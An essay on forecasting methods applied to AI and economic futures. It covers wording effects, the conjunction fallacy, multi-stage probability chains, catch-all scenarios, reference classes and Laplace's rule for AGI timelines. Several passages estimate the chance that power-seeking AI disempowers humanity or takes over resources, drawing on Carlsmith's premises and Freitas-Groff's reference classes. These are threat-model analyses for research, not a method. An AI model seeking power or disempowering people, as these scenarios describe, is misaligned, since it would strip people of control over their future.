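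A forecaster who asks about economic growth runs into Bertrand's paradox. Suppose all she knows is that growth in the fastest year of this century will be between 2% and 100%. If she spreads her probability evenly over that range, explosive growth (above 30%) gets 71%. She could also describe the same range by how long the economy would take to double, from 35 years down to one. Growth of 30% means doubling in about 2.6 years, so spreading her probability evenly over doubling times gives explosive growth 5%.

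In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes defended a version of the principle. He argued that because Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, the answer should not depend on them, and only 1/2 passes that test. This is a reasonable reply about circles, but it requires knowing which changes leave the problem the same, and nobody has found a similar symmetry between stagnation and collapse.

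### People drift toward equal shares

Experiments suggest that many forecasters apply something like the principle of indifference without noticing. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first brings to mind two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second brings to mind seven. Across three such pairs of questions, 49% of people who saw the second kind of wording gave the equal share it suggested (1/7 in this example), compared with 19% of people who saw the first kind.

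In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of the original studies with 603 Americans. The median answers to the two Sunday questions were 24% and 15%. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people gave a job candidate a median 70% chance of an offer when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten. But the effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and two did not replicate. A question about which of 30 shares would rise most showed no clear difference, and the wording did not change how many people chose to bet on such a share.

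Fox and Robert Clemen report in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that the drift toward equal shares weakens as people know more about the subject, but that even top experts in decision analysis are susceptible. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people produce estimates, also predicts a stronger drift when people have less information. If that is right, the drift should be especially large for futures without precedent, where nobody knows much.

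The problem persists when people trade in markets or give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes an experiment in which one group of traders bet on whether the Miami Heat basketball team would win 4–7 playoff games, 8–11 games or some other number, while another group had a single range of 4–11. The prices of the two narrow ranges added up to more than the price of the wide one. The study, *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), found similar patterns in real markets on economic statistics and horse races. According to the paper, some other theory might explain any one of its four results, but none explains them all. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same drift when people gave a lower and an upper probability.

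### Too much detail and too little

Adding detail to a scenario can only lower its probability, because every detail is one more thing that has to be true. But detail often makes a scenario feel more likely. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

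This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also checked whether people were misunderstanding the word "probable". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls. The students could choose red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, presumably because it looked more like the mostly green die.

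In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the lesson to futurists, asking how many details they add to their predictions. It also applies to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that follows AI development in great detail. The complete story is far less likely than its central claim, but it can still be useful. The mention of Poland may have shown some of the forecasters in Istanbul that an invasion was one way for relations to break down, and those who had not thought of it may have underestimated the risk. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that noticing the inconsistency doesn't tell a forecaster which of the two estimates to change.

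Counting people instead of judging percentages reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. Of the respondents, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. That share fell to 25% when they were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. A forecaster can try the same thing by imagining 100 possible futures and counting how many contain the broad event, then how many contain the detailed version.

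A forecaster can also make the opposite error and give a category too little probability because its description is vague. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "Death by accident" covers traffic accidents, drowning and electrocution, but people usually give it a higher probability when the description lists those causes. Listing the components of a possibility, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

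In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list. Both estimates are close to an equal split, which would be 17% each for six options and 33% each for three.

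Unpacking does not always improve an estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked four groups of expert physicians to estimate the chance of one outcome each. The groups gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer. These estimates add up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, and each was higher than the frequency in published studies. When half of a group of medical students estimated the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay and the other half estimated his chance of dying there, their averages added up to 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A forecaster who describes five kinds of AI catastrophe should describe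 the ways of avoiding one in as much detail.

### Multiplying many stages

Some forecasters try to control their intuitions by breaking a scenario into stages and multiplying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

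| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act with advanced abilities becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
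| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year. Fairly modest changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to raise the product that much. For example, replacing the first five figures with 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% gives about 20%.

Yudkowsky had already criticised this style of argument in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

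Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is failing to imagine what one would believe if the earlier stages had succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate faces six stages. There is a 10% chance that he is strong and passes each stage 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that he is weak and passes each 45% of the time. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is about 50%. His chance of passing all six is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or about 6%, whereas multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 2%. If he passes the first four, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 59%.

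People also overlook other routes to the same outcome that skip some of the stages, and they avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a true probability of 99%, the whole chain has a 90% chance, but a cautious person who writes 90% for each step gets 35%. Anyone who wants a low probability can get one by adding steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find such arguments especially persuasive.

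Multiplying is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected to calling the method a fallacy, and one comment quoted there says that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used it all the time. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Readers replied that Kaufman had not obviously made the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Kaufman had also made a later version that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed, which reduces the error caused by avoiding extreme probabilities.

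Adding up many small risks can produce the opposite bias, which *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares to the one Yudkowsky described. If an outcome has 20 independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.2%, its overall chance is about 4%. A forecaster who assigns at least 2% to every route gets at least 33%. Hickman's estimate that Xi Jinping had only a 72% chance of staying in power was probably too low for this reason. Carlsmith's chain is useful mainly because it lets people see where they disagree. The probability obtained by multiplying its steps is less reliable, and a forecaster should compare it with a direct estimate and with a chain for the opposite outcome.

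### Keeping some probability for the unlisted

If the probabilities of the named scenarios add up to 100%, the forecaster is claiming that nothing else can happen. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so no evidence could persuade her otherwise. She therefore needs to reserve some probability for a catch-all that covers every scenario she hasn't listed. Abner Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, used the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the claim that none of the theories scientists have seriously proposed is true.

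The history of science suggests that this share should often be large. Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that each part of a parent's body sent particles to its offspring. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Scientists had experiments to show them that something was wrong, but a forecaster who has left out the right scenario for 2100 may not find out for decades.

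Stanford's examples don't supply a probability, but a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation sometimes can. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 moths, and 12 of them are the only members of their species in the catch. The method gives a 12% chance that the next moth will belong to a species she has not yet caught. The reasoning is that if she picked one of the 100 moths at random, there would be a 12% chance that its species was missing from the other 99.

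Suppose a historian lists 40 turning points in the world economy, and ten of them are each the only one of their kind. The same method gives a 25% chance that the next turning point will be of a new kind. But the estimate depends on how the historian sorts them. If every turning point counts as unique, it is 100%, and if the only kinds are "technology" and "politics", with several examples of each, it is 0%. Good–Turing estimation also assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which is doubtful if advanced AI changes how turning points happen. The method is probably most useful for checking whether a small catch-all probability, such as 1%, is too low.

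A catch-all is also hard to update, because nobody can say how likely a piece of news would be under scenarios that haven't been listed. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 10%, and news arrives that had a 20% chance under the named scenarios taken together. If the news had a 2% chance under the unlisted scenarios, the catch-all falls to about 1%. If it had a 90% chance, the catch-all rises to about 33%. The forecaster has no good way to choose between 2% and 90%. She can still compare the named scenarios with one another, because the odds between any two of them don't depend on the catch-all.

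### A list for 2100

Suppose a large forecasting team wants probabilities for the world economy up to the end of 2100. The team writes four scenarios and a catch-all:

- AI transformation: output grows by more than 30% in some year and reaches a record level, and most economists credit AI.
- Collapse: no year has such growth from any cause, and output falls to less than half its earlier peak.
- Stagnation: neither of these happens, and growth from 2027 averages less than 1% a year.
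- Continued growth: neither transformation nor collapse happens, there is no such burst of growth from another cause, and growth averages at least 1%.
- Catch-all: anything else, such as explosive growth from a source other than AI, or a world in which "output" no longer means anything.

A rapid recovery from a war doesn't count as a transformation, because a transformation requires a record level. If AI transforms the economy and the economy later collapses, the team counts that as a transformation, because the collapse test requires that no such growth ever occurred. To make the stagnation test equally strict, the team also requires that no other cause produced a burst of growth.

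Half the team, chosen at random, assigns probabilities to all five lines. The other half divides probability only between AI transformation happening and not happening. The numbers here are invented. The first half gives AI transformation 31% on average and the second gives it 40%, so the team suspects that the estimates drifted toward equal shares, which would be 20% with five lines and 50% with two.

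The model in Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines a person's actual support for an event with a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. In its simplest form, with w as the strength of the pull and N as the number of lines:

stated probability = w × (1/N) + (1 − w) × underlying belief

The equal share is 20% on the long list and 50% on the short one. This 30-point difference moved the answers by 9 points, so w is 9/30, or 0.3. The underlying belief in AI transformation is then (31 − 0.3 × 20)/0.7, or about 36%. The team corrects the other lines in the same way. The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong on both lists. In a small team, a gap of 9 points could also easily be chance.

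The correction lowers the catch-all from 13% to 10%. That may be a mistake, because the doctors gave too little probability to "none of the above" until someone listed some of the possibilities it covered. So the team tries to name some of what the catch-all contains, giving 4% to explosive growth from a source other than AI, 3% to an economy that nobody can measure, and 8% to everything it still can't name. These add up to 15%, so the team reduces the other scenarios' probabilities in proportion.

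| Scenario | Average answer | Without the drift | With a larger catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transformation | 31% | 36% | 34% |
| Collapse | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Stagnation | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| Continued growth | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| Catch-all | 13% | 10% | 15% |

Unpacking can raise an estimate too far, as it did for the heart attack patient, so 15% may be too high. For this list, the choice between 10% and 15% hardly matters. Even a catch-all of 40% would reduce AI transformation to 24% and continued growth to 21%, keeping the odds between them at about 8 to 7.

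## Using reference classes that fit only partly

The team's probabilities for 2100 came from its members' own judgment, with a correction for the wording of the list. A forecaster can check that judgment against reference classes of past cases that resemble the question in some ways and differ in others. Any one such class is usually a bad guide. If she uses several and notes what is wrong with each, she can at least see which answers have some support in the past and what she would have to assume to reach the others.

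### A bestseller with four poor classes

The course notes *combining forecasts* work through a small example. The question was whether the autobiography *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a given week. It had been first the week before and seventh the week before that. The forecaster had six weeks of charts, which gave him four classes:

- Of 15 books in the top three, five were still there a week later.
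- Of five books at number one, one was still in the top three.
- Of four books in the top three that had been in the top eight the week before, one stayed.
- Of two number ones that had been in the top eight the week before, one stayed.

The rates run from 20% to 50%, and the class most like *Will* contains only two books. The forecaster scored each class for how good it seemed and took a weighted average, which came to 30%. He then replaced the scores with a formula:

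weight = 1 / (s² + p(1 − p)/(n − 1))

Here p is the rate in the class, n is the number of cases, and s is a guess at how far the class's true rate might be from the right answer. He also added ten percentage points to the rate for the top three, because a book at number one should be more likely to stay than one at number three. The answer rose to 34%, and then to 36% when he gave less weight to a class that overlapped with another.

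Meanwhile a colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top for a while and that this one had been especially popular. The colleague put the probability that the book would stay well above 50%, and it stayed. One result proves little, but using a better reference class changed the forecast much more than all the work on the weights, which had moved it by only six points.

In the formula, the term with n shrinks as cases accumulate, but s² doesn't. For questions about advanced AI, nearly all the difficulty comes from s. Biologists can count hundreds of large animal species that died out after humans arrived, but counting more of them would not make a mammoth's situation any more like ours. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* describes a technique called multicalibration, which can make one model's predictions match the observed frequencies in many overlapping classes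 at once when outcomes are plentiful. It can't do this for human extinction, which has no recorded outcomes.

### Freitas-Groff's classes for AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried the same approach on superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is better than people at nearly all cognitive work. He knew of no earlier attempt. His paper won a second prize in an Open Philanthropy contest with 135 entries. Schukraft warned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning papers.

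Freitas-Groff asked how likely such AI would be to cause human extinction, and what share it would control of the resources now available to people. He gave reasons for and against trusting each reference class. The percentages below are his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Class | Resemblance to superhuman AGI | Main difference | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
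| Newly capable species (humans, other primates, invasive mammals) | Others suddenly face a more capable being | People get to design AI | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats (asteroids, supernovae, engineered diseases) | People argue that each could kill everyone | Most of them cannot pursue a goal | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | AGI would be an invention | No invention has ever caused human extinction | 3.9% | 14% |
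| Governments and corporations | They combine many minds into something more capable than one | They consist of people | – | 20% |
| Today's AI systems | The technology is related | They are much weaker and have killed few people | 0.07% | 31% |
| Faulty products (cars, drugs, meat) | AGI could have a serious defect | A defective car does not threaten the species | 2.3% | – |

The table's figure for species depends heavily on a judgment about which reference class to use. About half of all species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, died out soon after humans reached them. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape species is 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. If the class is all 450 or so species of primate, the average is 0.11%.

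These extinctions also took thousands of years, but he wanted an estimate for fifty years. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, which implies almost no extinctions in that time. He gave the other half to the assumption that the amount of computation matters, in which case fifty years would be enough for AI to do everything humans had done.

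He started with equal weights, then reduced the weight of near-duplicate classes and gave the most weight to species, followed by known extinction threats. His prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% and 4%. His prior for resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. The resource figure is an expected share, so 60% does not mean a 60% chance that AI takes over. It could describe a world in which AI runs most of the economy to people's benefit.

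The two averages for extinction come from the same classes but differ by a factor of more than 100 because the 4% is an ordinary arithmetic mean and the 0.03% is a geometric mean. A geometric mean averages the orders of magnitude, so a single tiny estimate can lower it a lot. Suppose four classes each give 1% and a fifth gives 2 in ten billion, which is Freitas-Groff's figure for the chance of dying from contaminated meat. The arithmetic mean is 0.8%, but the geometric mean is about 0.03%. If a forecaster thinks that one of her classes is the right one but doesn't know which, she should use the arithmetic mean, according to the rules of probability. So 4% is the better summary here, though it depends heavily on the classes with the highest rates.

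Freitas-Groff does not derive the ends of his ranges, but two figures lie near them. The low figure is the average for known extinction threats, about 1 in 19,000. For the high figure, 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) died out, and dividing that by the four genera of great apes gives 17%, or about 1 in 6. The range is wide mostly because AI can be compared either to a threat like an asteroid or to the human species.

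The range for resources is higher because history contains examples of the outcome. Humans use about half of the world's land, governments and companies hold a large part of its wealth, and a few inventions have transformed society. None of this required anyone's extinction. The 26% looks like a slip, because the matching geometric means are 0.8% for the first ten years and 3% for all time, and the fifty-year figure should fall between them. Even a figure in that range is far above 0.03%, so his conclusion that AI control is much more likely than extinction still holds.

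The 2070 deadline is also doubtful. Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures start when superhuman AGI appears, so they fit that date only if AGI appears almost immediately. He called the exercise rough and expected people to adjust the results. He concluded that the risk was too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the reference classes did not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

A reference class can also be informative without supplying a rate. Humans wiped out 62 to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them for much longer. If the comparison between AI and species is sound, the speed at which AI arrives should matter a great deal.

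### Whether AI extinction has a class at all

Tetlock thinks that even events that look unique, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring, belong to some class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the related view that every event is unique in some way, so uniqueness depends on how one defines the class. Tetlock's three classes for a Greek exit from the euro were nested, with forced changes of currency the narrowest and failed negotiations the widest. A forecaster can start with the narrowest class and move outwards until there are enough cases to count.

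The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can use induction, which means counting past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past cases can be more or less similar to the event being forecast, but they think Tetlock's examples are far less unusual than human extinction from AI. They say we can't learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

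A forecaster can use deduction from a reliable theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has deduced that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

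The forecaster can instead report a subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess. She then doesn't have to explain her reasoning, but it must still rest on past cases or a theory. A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure skill on events this rare. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) also say in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they did not design their tournaments to assess such risks. A forecaster with a model must allow for the chance that it is wrong, and no model can estimate that chance, so her final number is still a guess.

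Tetlock's nested classes help show why the objection to induction is strong. His three classes for Greece all have members. For AI, the two narrowest classes, human extinctions caused by AI and human extinctions of any kind, are empty. The first class with any members is extinctions of other species. That class also leaves out the question of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider central, since species such as mammoths had no influence over what humans were like.

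We can't use Freitas-Groff's reference classes to choose between 0.1% and 5%, but they do make 90% or one in a billion harder to defend. Anyone who gives an estimate that extreme has to explain why one class, or one causal argument, deserves nearly all the weight.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had called a risk "negligible", a word that readers understand very differently. She also argued that numbers let people compare how they would react to news. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and Hickman puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and Hickman gives it 80%. If the attack happens, Hickman's estimate of extinction risk rises only to 10.2%, because she expected the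 attack. In her example, the sceptic's estimate rises a thousandfold, to one in a thousand.

That last step is impossible on her own figures. The chance of an attack followed by extinction cannot exceed the chance of extinction, which the sceptic put at one in a million. Dividing by the 1% chance of an attack shows that the chance of extinction given an attack is at most 1 in 10,000. The mistake, if anything, supports her case, because nobody could have found it if she had written only that the sceptic would become "somewhat more worried".

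Hickman also thinks people can hold AI forecasters to account by watching who is repeatedly wrong about short-range AI questions. She compares this to forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, Foreign Policy published an article saying that Russia probably would not attack, and Al Jazeera published one saying that it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February.

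This is a good reason to write numbers down, but a weaker reason to believe them. Invasions have many precedents, and the invasion forecast was tested within months. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of AI risk, but not to making such forecasts for research or private decisions.

### Classes chosen for their answer

Yudkowsky complains that people choose the reference class after deciding on the answer. He argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list in 2005. Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson (2005) had suggested a class for such claims in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, made up of predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before. Researchers could collect these predictions and count how many came true, and how soon.

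Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show when he thought of it. He asked why not use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that no list of cases existed, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember successes or failures according to the conclusion they wanted. He argued that an outside view requires a class so obvious that a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing.

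Hanson thought this standard was much too strict. People nearly always believe their own case is special, and their detailed reasoning is so often bad that even a crude comparison tends to improve on it. He pointed to simple linear formulas, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

The dispute continued in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where Yudkowsky described "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Whatever happens with AI, one of three people in this dispute will be able to say afterwards that his class was right. Hanson had grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and inferred that the next such change could make the economy double every week or two. A commenter called taw grouped AI with beliefs in a coming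 new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky could have answered with the origin of life and the start of human design, after which nothing went on as before.

Yudkowsky contrasts forecasting AI with predicting when a student will finish their homework. The student expects to finish eight days before the deadline, but expected much the same for the last three assignments and finished those a day or two before it. The new assignment resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble each other, which Yudkowsky compares to drawing another ball from the same barrel. He would therefore ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different. He thinks AI has no such close precedents, so he would reason about causes and settle for vague conclusions.

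Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum. He thought the important issue was whether the concepts in an argument had proved useful elsewhere, and he doubted that this was true of "intelligence" and "self-improvement" as Yudkowsky used them.

Both criticisms seem right. People can choose a causal story for its conclusion as easily as they can choose a reference class for its conclusion. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had many classes available for every question, and some still did very well, so having a choice of classes doesn't rule out good forecasts. But their questions resolved within about a year, so a forecaster who kept choosing badly would have found out.

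*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) tries to settle the matter by using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting for known causes. In one of its examples, causes were the better guide. The speed of individual processors had risen steadily for decades, so an outside view suggested that it would keep rising. An analysis of energy use and heat suggested that the trend would break around 2005, and it broke in 2004. One commenter later checked the industry's official roadmaps and found that engineers had warned of the obstacles well in advance, but until 2005 had still set targets that assumed much faster chips. This gives Hanson some support, because the engineers had identified the right causes but not adjusted their numbers for them.

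### What people now call the outside view

Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". Kokotajlo recommended the outside view in his 2019 summary of the tournament evidence. Two years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he asked people to stop using the phrase. He had heard it applied to extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, distrusting anything weird, and starting from a low, intuitive prior. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive.

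Kokotajlo uses all these methods himself but objects to calling them "the outside view". The outside view became respectable because of evidence about reference classes, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term still involved one. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have a dataset, or may only mean that the idea sounds like science fiction. People who adjust a forecast because their friends are biased towards it usually choose the size of the adjustment by intuition and ignore biases in the other direction.

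He suggests naming the method actually used, so a comparison with few cases or weak similarities should be called an analogy. By that standard, most of Freitas-Groff's classes are analogies, even though they have numbers attached.

### Testing a class before relying on it

These disputes suggest some checks that a forecaster can apply to any class.

A forecaster can ask whether she chose the class before she knew its rate. The species class, which compares humans facing AI with animals facing humans, does badly on this test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already compared humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose fate depends on people, to explain why AI might be dangerous, and everyone who uses the comparison knows how the animals fared. Writing down the rule for membership and then having someone who doesn't know the purpose collect the cases would help. Hanson's class of unprecedented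 predictions might be useful if researchers built it that way.

A forecaster can also ask whether the members of a reference class resemble one another more than they resemble the target. If they do, the target probably belongs to a different population. Mammoths and giant kangaroos, for example, have far more in common with each other than either has with a civilisation that builds its own successor. But a class can also pass this check because its members have little in common. AI hardly stands out among cars, drugs and meat, yet their average defect rate provides almost no information about AI.

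Finally, a forecaster can change the reference class slightly and check whether the answer changes tenfold. For the hydroelectric dam, changing the class moved the budget by a factor of less than 1.5, so a planner can use the average. For AI, replacing humans with the great apes divides the rate by eight, and replacing them with all primates divides it by 450. A forecaster who reports only the average of the ape and primate figures hides her most important finding, which is how much the rate depends on the class.

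A class that fails these checks can still show what an opinion depends on. In Freitas-Groff's exercise, the only class that puts extinction above about 50% is the megafauna that met humans, with no allowance for other intelligent species. Someone who puts the risk that high should be ready to explain why humans are the right comparison and chimpanzees are not. They could reasonably answer that humans are the most intelligent case, but that is an argument about causes, and people can dispute it on those grounds.

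AI is clearly an invention, but Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates based on earlier inventions also differ by a factor of ten, from 0.6% to 6.3%. His formula implies that he counted about 80 threatening inventions for the low estimate and about seven for the high one. None of these inventions caused an extinction, so the estimate depends on how many he counted and on the formula that turns zero extinctions into a probability.

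## Setting a prior from the fact that something has not happened yet

A long wait for an event that has never happened is evidence about how likely it is. For example, AI researchers failed to build AGI in each of the 64 years before 2020. Dividing successes by years gives a yearly chance of 0/64, which would mean AGI could never be built. Statisticians have several rules for turning a run of failures into a more sensible estimate, and Ord used one of them to get his figure of 1 in 2,000 for the most important century. The rules are easy to apply and give nearly the same answers after a long wait, but very different ones when the wait has just begun.

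### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise. He then applied the principle of indifference to that chance, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence.

The rule can be derived by picturing a marker dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1, where its distance from the left end is the unknown chance of success. Each trial is another point dropped at random, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the marker. After n failures, there are n + 1 points on the line, including the marker, which is furthest left. The next point is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the left-to-right order, whatever the order of the earlier points. It lands to the left of the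 marker only if it takes the first place, so its chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

If some trials have succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). This is as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first trial, which statisticians call virtual observations.

In 2021 Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He started counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66 and the chance of failure is 65/66. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 66/67. The chance that all of the next 16 years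 fail is therefore:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves about 80%. So the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### What the rule would have said in 1956

Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance that the first year succeeds. It gives a 1/11 chance that the first ten years all fail, so someone at Dartmouth who trusted the rule would have expected AGI within a decade with 91% probability. The facts about AI would have been the same if she had used trials of a different length, but the probability would have been 120/121, or 99%, with 120 monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials.

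The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the people at Dartmouth really were very optimistic, since they proposed to make a significant advance with ten men in two months. He also showed that the unit of time hardly matters once enough time has passed. Assuming no AGI before 2028, he got about a 10% chance of AGI from 2028 to 2036, whether he counted in days or in years.

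Davidson doubted that even the Dartmouth group would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, and thought they would have been wrong to do so. He agreed about the unit, but added that it stops mattering only after the rule implies that AGI probably already exists. This seems right, though the unit is the smaller problem. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived yet. Anyone in 1956 had another reason to doubt it, because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

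### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson repairs Laplace's method by replacing its assumption that every chance is equally likely. He uses a beta distribution instead, one of a family of curves that spread probability over the values from 0 to 1. Laplace's flat line belongs to this family. The forecaster chooses a curve by setting two numbers.

The first-trial probability, p, is the chance she would have given to success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how stubbornly she holds to that opinion as failures arrive. After n failures, her chance for the next trial is:

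1 / (1/p + n/v)

With one virtual success, the chances for successive years cancel as they did before. The chance of no success in the next m trials after n failures is:

(1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. Davidson preferred 1/300, which amounts to starting with 299 virtual failures instead of one. The chance of no AGI from 2021 to 2036 is then (299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16), or 363/379, so the chance of AGI is about 4%. The same formula gives other starting points:

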